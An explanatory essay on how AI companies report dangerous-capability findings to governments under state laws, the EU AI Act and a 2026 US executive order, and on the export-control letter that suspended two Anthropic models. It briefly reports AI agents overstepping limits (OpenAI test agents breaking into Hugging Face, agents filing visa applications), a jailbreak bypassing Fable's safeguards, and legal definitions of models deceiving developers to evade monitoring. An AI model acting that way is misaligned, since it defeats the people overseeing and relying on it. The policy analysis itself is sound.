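# Confidential industry reports and secret government decisions about transformative AI

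## What AI companies tell governments in confidence, and what governments can do with it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) test their systems before release, and they share some of the results only with governments. A test might show that a new model can break into well-defended computer networks or give real help to someone making a biological weapon. An ability that could help cause mass harm is called a *dangerous capability*. Such abilities tend to appear first in *frontier models*, which are at or near the highest general capability of their time. A company makes a *confidential report* when it gives a government safety or capability information on the understanding that the government will not publish it. This creates *regulator-only knowledge*, which officials have but the public and most legislators do not. *Public disclosure* means publishing the information so that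 anyone can read and dispute it.

None of this would be very controversial if officials merely filed what they received. But a government that thinks *transformative AI* is near (AI that would change society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) may decide something large on the strength of findings that almost nobody else has seen. The decisions at issue are these:

- *Emergency measures* are quick protective steps. Officials learn, say, that a model can take over hospital software, and they order public hospitals to disconnect the affected machines by the weekend.
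- *State AI projects* are large government-led programmes to build or take over advanced AI. A government that moved the chips and staff of its leading companies into one guarded facility would be running one.
- *Halt orders* tell a company to stop training, releasing or using a model. The US government issued one in June 2026 that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models of the AI company Anthropic, offline.

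The categories overlap, since a halt order can also be an emergency measure. What officials can decide in private depends on what information reaches them, which in turn depends on who must file reports, which office receives them, who may read them, and whether a records request can force their release.

### The state reporting laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the biggest AI companies to file reports with the state. The laws share most of their wording. They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. All three define *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property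 damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), usually known as SB 53, requires large developers to file two kinds of report with the state's Office of Emergency Services. The first summarizes any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal use*, meaning use of the model inside the company, often before outsiders have access. It is due every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule. The second reports any *critical safety incident* and is due within 15 days of discovery. If the incident puts somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must also tell a suitable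 authority within 24 hours. An incident report need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether internal use played a part.

The emergency office must restrict internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The California Legislature exempted these summaries, incident reports and reports from whistleblowing employees from the state's Public Records Act, reasoning that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials may share incident reports and employee reports with legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the list of documents they may share does not include internal-use summaries.

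Suppose a company uses an unreleased model in-house and finds that it can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. Nobody has been harmed and the model has deceived no one, so there is no critical safety incident. The company writes an assessment and reports the finding in its next quarterly summary, which goes to a handful of people in the emergency office. A reporter's records request for the summary fails, and a legislator has no listed way to get it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model (with redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security), so the public learns something if the company later releases this one. That duty doesn't arise while the model stays in-house. The finding most likely to prompt a halt order or a state AI project is therefore reported through the most closed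 channel.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's frontier AI law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires companies to file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The office may share internal-use summaries and incident reports with "other governmental entities" at its discretion, which is broad enough to include federal agencies and perhaps legislative committees. The copies it shares remain exempt from public disclosure.

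Illinois went back to the Californian model for internal-use summaries, with need-to-know access and no mention of them among the documents that officials may pass to legislators. Its novelty is the audit. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law, signed on 6 July 2026 and in effect from 1 January 2027, is the first in any state to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) the audits start in 2028 and recur every year. The auditor gets unredacted material, though the company may insist on review at its own premises and forbid note-taking. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. State officials can ask for the report too, but again subject to redactions, so a private auditor may well see more than the state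 does. (The law's records exemption does anticipate that some unredacted copies will end up in state files.)

Legislators are entitled mainly to a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. California's first is due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 1 January 2028, and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. So none was due by the end of 2026, a year when officials were making decisions about frontier models.

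Even the incident reports may catch little. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tried the three laws on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing internally. The laws define a critical safety incident identically, in four categories, and three of them need actual harm. Theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) counts only if somebody dies or suffers injury, for example. The remaining category covers a model that

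- uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring,
- does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and
- thereby demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the first two conditions were arguable and the last was the hardest to meet, since the break-in caused limited monetary harm and no physical injury. On their reading, OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the break-in, and it published its account voluntarily. They add that if a company must report only the risk assessments it makes, and the law sets no minimum for those assessments, the company has a reason to make fewer of them or to make them badly.

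They propose more sharing as well as more reporting, arguing that information about a national-security risk is of little use "if locked away in a state agency in Illinois". That seems right if government is to act well on what it learns. The state offices can do little themselves. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no power to stop a model, and violations carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million each, which only the state's attorney general can seek. All three laws also exclude risk from "lawful activity of the federal government" from what they count as catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. For those reasons alone, a federally run AI project could fall largely outside these reporting channels.

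### The European Union

In Europe, the main recipient is the European Commission, through its AI Office. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess the risks of those models and report serious incidents to the Office. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice accompanying the Act also send the Office a full safety report on each such model. They publish a summary only to the extent needed to assess or reduce the risk.

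Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act must protect intellectual property, trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. But the Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have confidentiality arrangements with them. Arnold and Llerena welcome this, because the AI Office may soon hold information that matters for American safety. Such an exchange would be between executives, though, so two governments could share a finding without the public in either place knowing of it.

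A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 also fails regulators, because it only appears to balance companies' secrets against regulators' needs. It proposes giving regulators access on terms that are confidential but enforceable. This is a useful reminder that officials have to get secret findings before anyone needs to worry about what they do with them. The Commission is better placed than California's emergency office to act on the findings it does get. Article 93 of the Act gives it something close to a power to issue halt orders, because it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine.

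### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The main US federal channel dates from 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409. Its testing provisions concern advanced cyber capabilities only, so a finding about biological weapons falls outside its benchmarks. It sets up the following arrangement:

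1. Several agencies, among them the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the US signals-intelligence service, develop classified benchmarks and a threshold.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may, if it wishes, ask whether a model under development qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
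4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, which can come well before the public release, though some press accounts don't make this distinction clear. The order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement, and it leaves every agency's other legal powers unchanged. An official who saw something alarming during the 30 days could not use the order to block the release and would have to rely on another law.

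A nearly identical draft with a 90-day window had been ready for signature in late May. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks pressed the president overnight to drop it, and that Trump called off the ceremony, saying he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the US lead over China.

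The version that survived was criticized from opposite sides. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called it a "significant win for the military-industrial complex" and mocked its claim to be voluntary. Both could be right. The order is a weak restraint on companies, since they may decline to take part, but it could give the executive a strong source of private knowledge. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises companies on such rules, pointed out that the order puts an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian standards body, in charge of judging commercial AI. It added that developers may not know in advance whether a model crosses a classified threshold, that the criteria don't go through the public comment usual for federal standards, and that voluntary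 arrangements tend to become expected.

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework is unclassified but unpublished, and that its benchmarks and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the companies under test, had reviewed a draft. Two days later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

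In September the White House still had not released the framework or said when it might, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review, or even confirm that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, wrote to the White House to ask for publication. The group's Tim Harper told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

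The group's request is modest. There are decent reasons to classify a test that shows how well a model attacks computers, and publishing a threshold might help a developer train a model to score just below it. It is much harder to see what harm would come from publishing an unclassified document about who takes part, on what terms, and what happens after a bad result.

### Congress and the White House

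In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions, Anews reported, citing Axios. The briefings covered the companies' new models and their implications for cybersecurity, and were among the first of their kind on Capitol Hill. At the time, Anthropic was holding back its Mythos Preview model because it feared the damage the model could do by exploiting security flaws, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers.

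Committee members cannot freely debate what they learn in a classified session, and these sessions depended on the companies' cooperation because the companies had no duty to report. In a less secret demonstration the same week, committee members watched AI models with their safeguards removed explain how to stage attacks. Representative August Pfluger afterward called what he had seen "very scary" and asked for guardrails. He could tell reporters about the demonstration, which is generally not possible with information restricted to regulators.

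A centre in the Commerce Department is largely responsible for the executive branch's technical testing of frontier models. Formerly called CAISI, it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after the president decided to call AI "super intelligence". On 8 November, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, reported that officials of the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story describes the centre as an independent division of the department and notes concerns about that independence.

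The informal channel may be innocent, since a White House that may have to act quickly has good reason to want to hear directly from the testers. But it leaves fewer documents for a congressional committee or a court to request later, and it puts the people who measure the danger in closer contact with people who would rather not slow the industry down. Whether the arrangement is innocent depends on what was communicated, and the AP's sources established only that the channel exists.

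The other new body is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump set up on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. The Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) that the task force is to coordinate the federal effort on AI and consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. It answers to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make its recommendations.

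Clayton has been fairly open about one likely recommendation. On 17 October, he said that the task force was considering mandatory incident reports for AI developers, according to MeriTalk (2026). He gave the example of Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. He presented mandatory reporting as a way to build on the White House Accord, voluntary safety commitments that AI companies signed in late September and that Trump called "morally binding". Clayton wants a "candid and comprehensive" exchange in which "the government is informed" and developers can carry on.

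A federal reporting rule could improve on the state laws, especially if it covered near misses such as the Hugging Face break-in. It could also leave the states with fewer reports, because all three state laws let a company satisfy its duty to report incidents by meeting a federal standard that the state has recognised as equivalent. New York would still receive copies of the reports made under that standard, but California's law does not require that the state receive any, so California legislators could end up with less information than they have now. How the rule would affect regulator-only knowledge depends on whether Congress would see the reports, which Clayton has not addressed in public.

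As of December 2026, the channels compare as follows.

| Channel | What the executive learns | What the legislature learns | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Incident reports within 15 days; quarterly summaries of internal-use risk | Incident reports if officials choose to pass them on; anonymised yearly report from 2027 | Companies' safety frameworks; summaries of risk assessments when a model comes out, with redactions |
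| New York, RAISE Act (in effect from January 2027) | Incident reports within 72 hours; quarterly summaries of internal-use risk | Yearly report to legislative leaders from 2028; perhaps individual filings, at the office's discretion | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 (in effect from January 2027) | Incident reports within 72 hours; quarterly summaries of internal-use risk; audit reports with redactions | Incident reports if officials choose to pass them on; yearly report by 2029 | Much the same as in California, plus redacted audits from 2028 |
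| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Incident reports; full safety reports from companies that signed the Code | No separate channel in Article 78 | Summaries of safety reports, where the risk calls for them |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Classified test results; access to models up to 30 days before trusted partners, if the company agrees | No reporting duty in the order | The order itself; the framework was still unpublished in September |
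| Company briefings to House committee staff, April 2026 | Nothing through this channel | Classified briefings for staff | That the briefings took place |
| CAISSI's informal line to the White House | A White House office hears from the testers directly | That the line exists, from the press | That the line exists, from the press |
| Super Intelligence Force | Recommendations due by 1 February 2027; perhaps mandatory incident reports later | Whatever the president passes on | Clayton's public remarks, and whatever the president publishes |

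## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter. Within hours, the company switched off its two most powerful models for every customer worldwide, and they stayed off for 18 days. The executive order of 2 June had given officials no power to do this, so they used export control law, which exists to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign adversaries.

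### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The model has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, but Fable has safeguards meant to block that sort of work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get past those safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had then approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials seem to remember this differently. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*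 describes them as accusing Anthropic of ignoring the June executive order and launching without explicit approval. (Since that order is voluntary, it is unclear what approval Anthropic could have needed.)

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its computing power, soon found that users could bypass Fable's safeguards, which is known as a *jailbreak*. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) describes what followed in detail. Amazon told Anthropic. Then, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat it posed to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day. He described the jailbreak but also stressed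 that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

On Friday, the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline and that the government had given no earlier sign that it saw a national security threat. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* reports that administration officials told the Wall Street Journal they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. These accounts are hard to reconcile because the letter came on Friday afternoon, and the person close to Anthropic who spoke to Reuters said the government first made contact that same day.

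The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter, which News Times carried as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement applied "until further notice".

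Lutnick had not banned the models. US citizens in the United States could lawfully have kept using Fable, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this kind of control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

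### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and the two sides talked almost daily. On 16 June Bloomberg published the letter, so outsiders could see the legal grounds for the first time.

Ten days later, Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Its terms, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, exempted the organisations listed in an annex, and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the exemption covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed offline for several more days, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos. This is easier to explain if officials cared more about who was using the models than about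 the safeguards.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected US organisations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, which also reported that Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the requests at issue, at the price of rejecting more harmless programming tasks. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic agreed to do in return:

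- detect and address security risks proactively;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report any malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments. Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for how serious a jailbreak is.

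The settlement therefore added another reporting channel, based on an agreement between one company and one department. The reported terms do not require either side to tell Congress or the public what information passes through it.

OpenAI faced a milder restriction. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the process wasn't "quite" the one he thought optimal. After what had happened to Anthropic, a company had good reason not to treat such a request as voluntary.

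### How export law reached a chatbot

The legal mechanism works like this:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through a body of rules called the Export Administration Regulations.
2. BIS ordinarily publishes a list of controlled items, so that any company can look up whether it needs a licence. The Biden administration moved to put model weights on the list in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped that rule a few months later.
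3. BIS can bypass the list by sending an *"is informed" letter*, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once and involves no public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It does not publish them, though they often come before broader public restrictions.
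4. The letter needs a legal ground, and Lutnick gave two. One regulation, § 744.22(b), covers items at unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. A section of the 2018 Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security.
5. The *deemed export* rule extends all this to people inside the United States. If a US firm hands controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its San Francisco office, the law treats the firm as having exported it to Canada.

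The weakest part of the legal argument is the assumption that using a model counts as receiving its technology. The deemed export rule applies only when a company *releases* technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to describe a chat with Fable as a release. The user gets an answer to a prompt but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that under BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on the bureau's website, remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have little point if the law already covered it.

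Commerce has two possible replies. One is that access to a model may amount to release after all if foreign laboratories can extract its abilities through *distillation*, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training a copy on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes finished programs.

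Rozenshtein offers the other reply. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include a model's *answers* if they help somebody build a controlled hacking tool. This seems the better argument, but it isn't in the letter. The letter names the models themselves and doesn't identify any dangerous outputs or any controlled items they would help to build.

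The order's breadth is a further problem. Lutnick used a regulation about military intelligence in a short list of countries to restrict everyone who was not a US citizen or lawful resident. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about foreign military intelligence some factual basis, but found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that ground. Jimmy Goodrich, a specialist at the University of California, noted that the order barred even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research. He called it "not well thought-out" in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a more charitable reading, that officials wanted a safety intervention and export control was the only tool immediately available. On that reading,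 the order's breadth was probably a by-product of using export control.

Other departments had no formal say in the order. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters need no such sign-off and that this one had gone through no interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). He may be right about the letters in general, but Lutnick had also invoked the Act's section on emerging technologies. Members of Congress had asked in June whether that section required the Commerce Department to consult other agencies and notify the public before controlling a new technology.

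The courts offer only a limited check. The 2018 Act exempts most of Commerce's actions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging federal agencies, so judges lack their usual power to strike down a letter because the department gave poor reasons for it. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington considered a claim that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but set a high bar for such claims to succeed.

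Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic with developers in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June. It claims that the order exceeded the Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), which is the sort of claim that can survive the exemption. A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls, so the government could argue that nothing remained for a judge to undo. (Courts sometimes hear disputes over short-lived measures that may well recur, and Lutnick's warning that he could reimpose the controls would help Legion there.)

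### Why the government acted

Anthropic said on the night of the shutdown that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It had seen the technique find a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same level of ability. No tester had found a *universal jailbreak*, which unlocks a wide range of a model's cyber capabilities. Anthropic argued that every company's safeguards have narrow holes, so applying this standard to all of them would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

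David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's side in a post on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass the guardrails separating Fable from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The administration then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks was partly relaying what others had told him, but he had a fair point about consistency. Anthropic had warned for months that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, so it could hardly expect officials to be unconcerned when somebody reported a way to reach Mythos's cyber capabilities.

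Jassy had warned about every company's models, but Lutnick restricted only Anthropic's, which weakens the administration's case. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute. The public evidence doesn't show that he was wrong, but a published standard would have made it much easier to dismiss the suspicion of a connection.

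The reasons in circulation also implied different ways for the order to end.

| Reason for the order | Where it came from | What would have ended the order |
|---|---|---|
| People could bypass Fable's safeguards | Sacks's post of 13 June | Anthropic fixes the bypass |
| Government systems were not ready for such a model | An administration official, speaking to Axios on 12 June | Agencies strengthen their own defences, perhaps within weeks |
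| Foreign military intelligence might get the models | Lutnick's letter | A later letter from BIS, on criteria the letter did not give |
| A China-linked group had perhaps gained access to Mythos | One unnamed source, speaking to Semafor | Unknown |

The official's remark about readiness, in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), is especially hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". Even if Anthropic had patched Fable the next morning, it could still have had to wait for federal agencies to secure their networks.

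The suspicion about China rests on thin evidence. Albergotti (2026) reported it in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, citing a single person familiar with the matter, and could not establish which organisation had gained access, how it had done so or how the White House knew. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access when discussing the bypass or the controls, and that the company prohibits use of its products from within China. Financial Express later wrote that the group may have used the bypass Amazon found, but Albergotti had not reported that. If outsiders had reached Mythos itself, repairing Fable's safeguards would not have addressed that. The suspicion would explain why Lutnick chose a regulation on foreign military intelligence, but it would also mean that officials kept one of their main reasons from Anthropic.

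Amazon told reporters only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. The origin of its finding is uncertain. Politico's source said the government asked Amazon for feedback on the model, while Nolan's account describes a chance remark. A source told Reuters that Jassy was among the technology leaders who raised concerns that week, so he may not have been alone.

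Kessler was the most senior official to answer questions about this in Congress. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him about Jassy's reported role, he would neither confirm nor deny it. He denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said the order was "based on our evaluation" of the danger if the model spread, S&P Global reported. When she pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the testing centre was then called.

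Kessler and the newspapers may both be right, since a call can prompt an evaluation. But only about a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the letter. The centre had a testing partnership with Anthropic and may already have had results. If it did, it still needs to be explained why results that had apparently not stopped the launch on Tuesday justified a worldwide order on Friday. The reason might be in the evaluation itself, but the public had only Kessler's description of it.

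### What the experts and Congress asked

Security specialists acted first. On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. More than 80 people had signed when Reuters first reported it, and Fortune (2026) counted more than 125 two days later, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the NSA. SC Media reported that the signatories considered Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They argued that the order took good tools from defenders while attackers could use others.

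This is fairly good evidence for Anthropic's view of the bypass, because the signatories could try the rival models themselves. It is weaker evidence about the order as a whole, because they could not see the government's evaluation or any evidence behind the suspicion about China. The partial release on 26 June addressed one of their complaints. Anthropic described the recipients as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, so some defenders got Mythos back before the public got Fable.

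On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, gives the full letter. The members asked what the factual basis was for finding a military-intelligence risk, who had done the technical evaluations, whether other public models had the same capability, when officials had first warned Anthropic, and who would decide on restoring access and by what criteria. They requested a reply by 26 June and offered a classified meeting if necessary.

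That offer makes it harder to argue that secrecy prevented an answer. The members could have heard sensitive evidence in private, and most of their questions were about procedure. Kessler testified the following month, after the models were back online, and partly addressed two of the questions, one about interagency review and one about who had done the evaluation.

At the hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies, and Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies rather than fund more enforcement. Kessler told them that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June executive order. That route is officially voluntary, but a company that hears Kessler's warning may reasonably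 conclude that it is safer to follow it.

### What was secret and what was only fast

Critics tended to treat the order's speed and secrecy as one problem, though each did different harm. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, for example, called export control the "fastest and least answerable" tool the administration had.

The shutdown was worldwide because the deadline left Anthropic no time to build a way of sorting its users by nationality. Issuing Lutnick's letter publicly with the same deadline would not have changed that. The deadline also ruled out public comment and, in practice, much consultation. More notice might have allowed a narrower cut-off, but it would also have left the bypass open for longer, which would have been dangerous if officials were right about the risk.

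The government kept the letter, the technical evaluation, any evidence about China and the conditions for lifting the order secret. Officials had a good reason not to describe the bypass in detail. But publishing the letter and the conditions for lifting the order that evening would not have delayed them and would hardly have helped an attacker. Just Security suggested that Commerce issue public guidance on the nature of the threat, the steps needed to address it and whether other models might face the same treatment. Mayer Brown described a more lasting fix, in which BIS could publish a control that set out the technical features of concern, so that every developer would know the threshold.

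Much of the secrecy failed within days. Anthropic announced the order that night, an official spoke to Axios the same day, Sacks and Semafor followed on Saturday, and Bloomberg had the letter by Tuesday. This happened largely because a product with hundreds of millions of users had gone offline and people wanted to know why. If Lutnick had sent the same letter about a model that only Anthropic's staff were using, some foreign employees would have lost access, but no customer would have noticed. An order against an unreleased model could therefore stay secret for far longer than this one did.

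The episode is also an imperfect test of confidential reporting. The warning came by telephone from the head of a company that was Anthropic's investor and cloud host, rather than through a state reporting law or the new federal framework, whose deadline was still seven weeks away. Anthropic had gone through weeks of government testing before the launch. According to Anthropic's side, the government had no objection when the testing ended, and the trouble began two days after the release, when Jassy brought up Fable on a call about something else.

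## The case against leaving dangerous-capability findings with a few officials

Critics of regulator-only knowledge worry most about decisions that, unlike the June order, leave no public trace, such as a quiet agreement to let a developer carry on using a dangerous model in-house. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. When a company discovers a dangerous capability, only a few of its own people and a few officials learn of it.
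2. What those people know, and what they don't, determines which responses they consider.
3. Nobody else can contest a decision before it takes effect if nobody else knows there is anything to decide.
4. Some decisions about transformative AI will be hard to reverse, so it may be too late to contest them afterwards.

The conclusion is that more people should learn of a dangerous finding before anyone acts on it. This doesn't require publishing instructions for an attack, and it leaves open how many people need to know and how much they need to know.

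### The premises and the objections to them

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gives one of the fullest versions of the argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that the public typically heard about a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expects company leaders to lengthen that delay once their systems can automate the company's own research, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. A few dozen people would then have to find out whether the systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and selected officials would read the reports and decide which worries to take seriously and which fixes cost too much.

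He has a rather cynical explanation of why the White House would be in that group. If a company didn't inform the president, a whistleblower might persuade the president to close the project. A president who already knew would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. Confidential reports to the government could therefore protect a company from scrutiny, rather than serving purely as oversight.

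One reader replied under the essay that AI progress is so predictable that outsiders could guess what a company nine months ahead had built. Anthropic's public warning about Mythos in 2026 lends this some support, but Anthropic chose to give it. Another commenter pointed out that without credible sources, people can dismiss such claims as hype, even if industry insiders and investors know better. The state reporting laws passed since Kokotajlo wrote the essay add only a few officials to the people who know. I think the premise should be that outsiders may have a fair idea of what exists but can't prove it.

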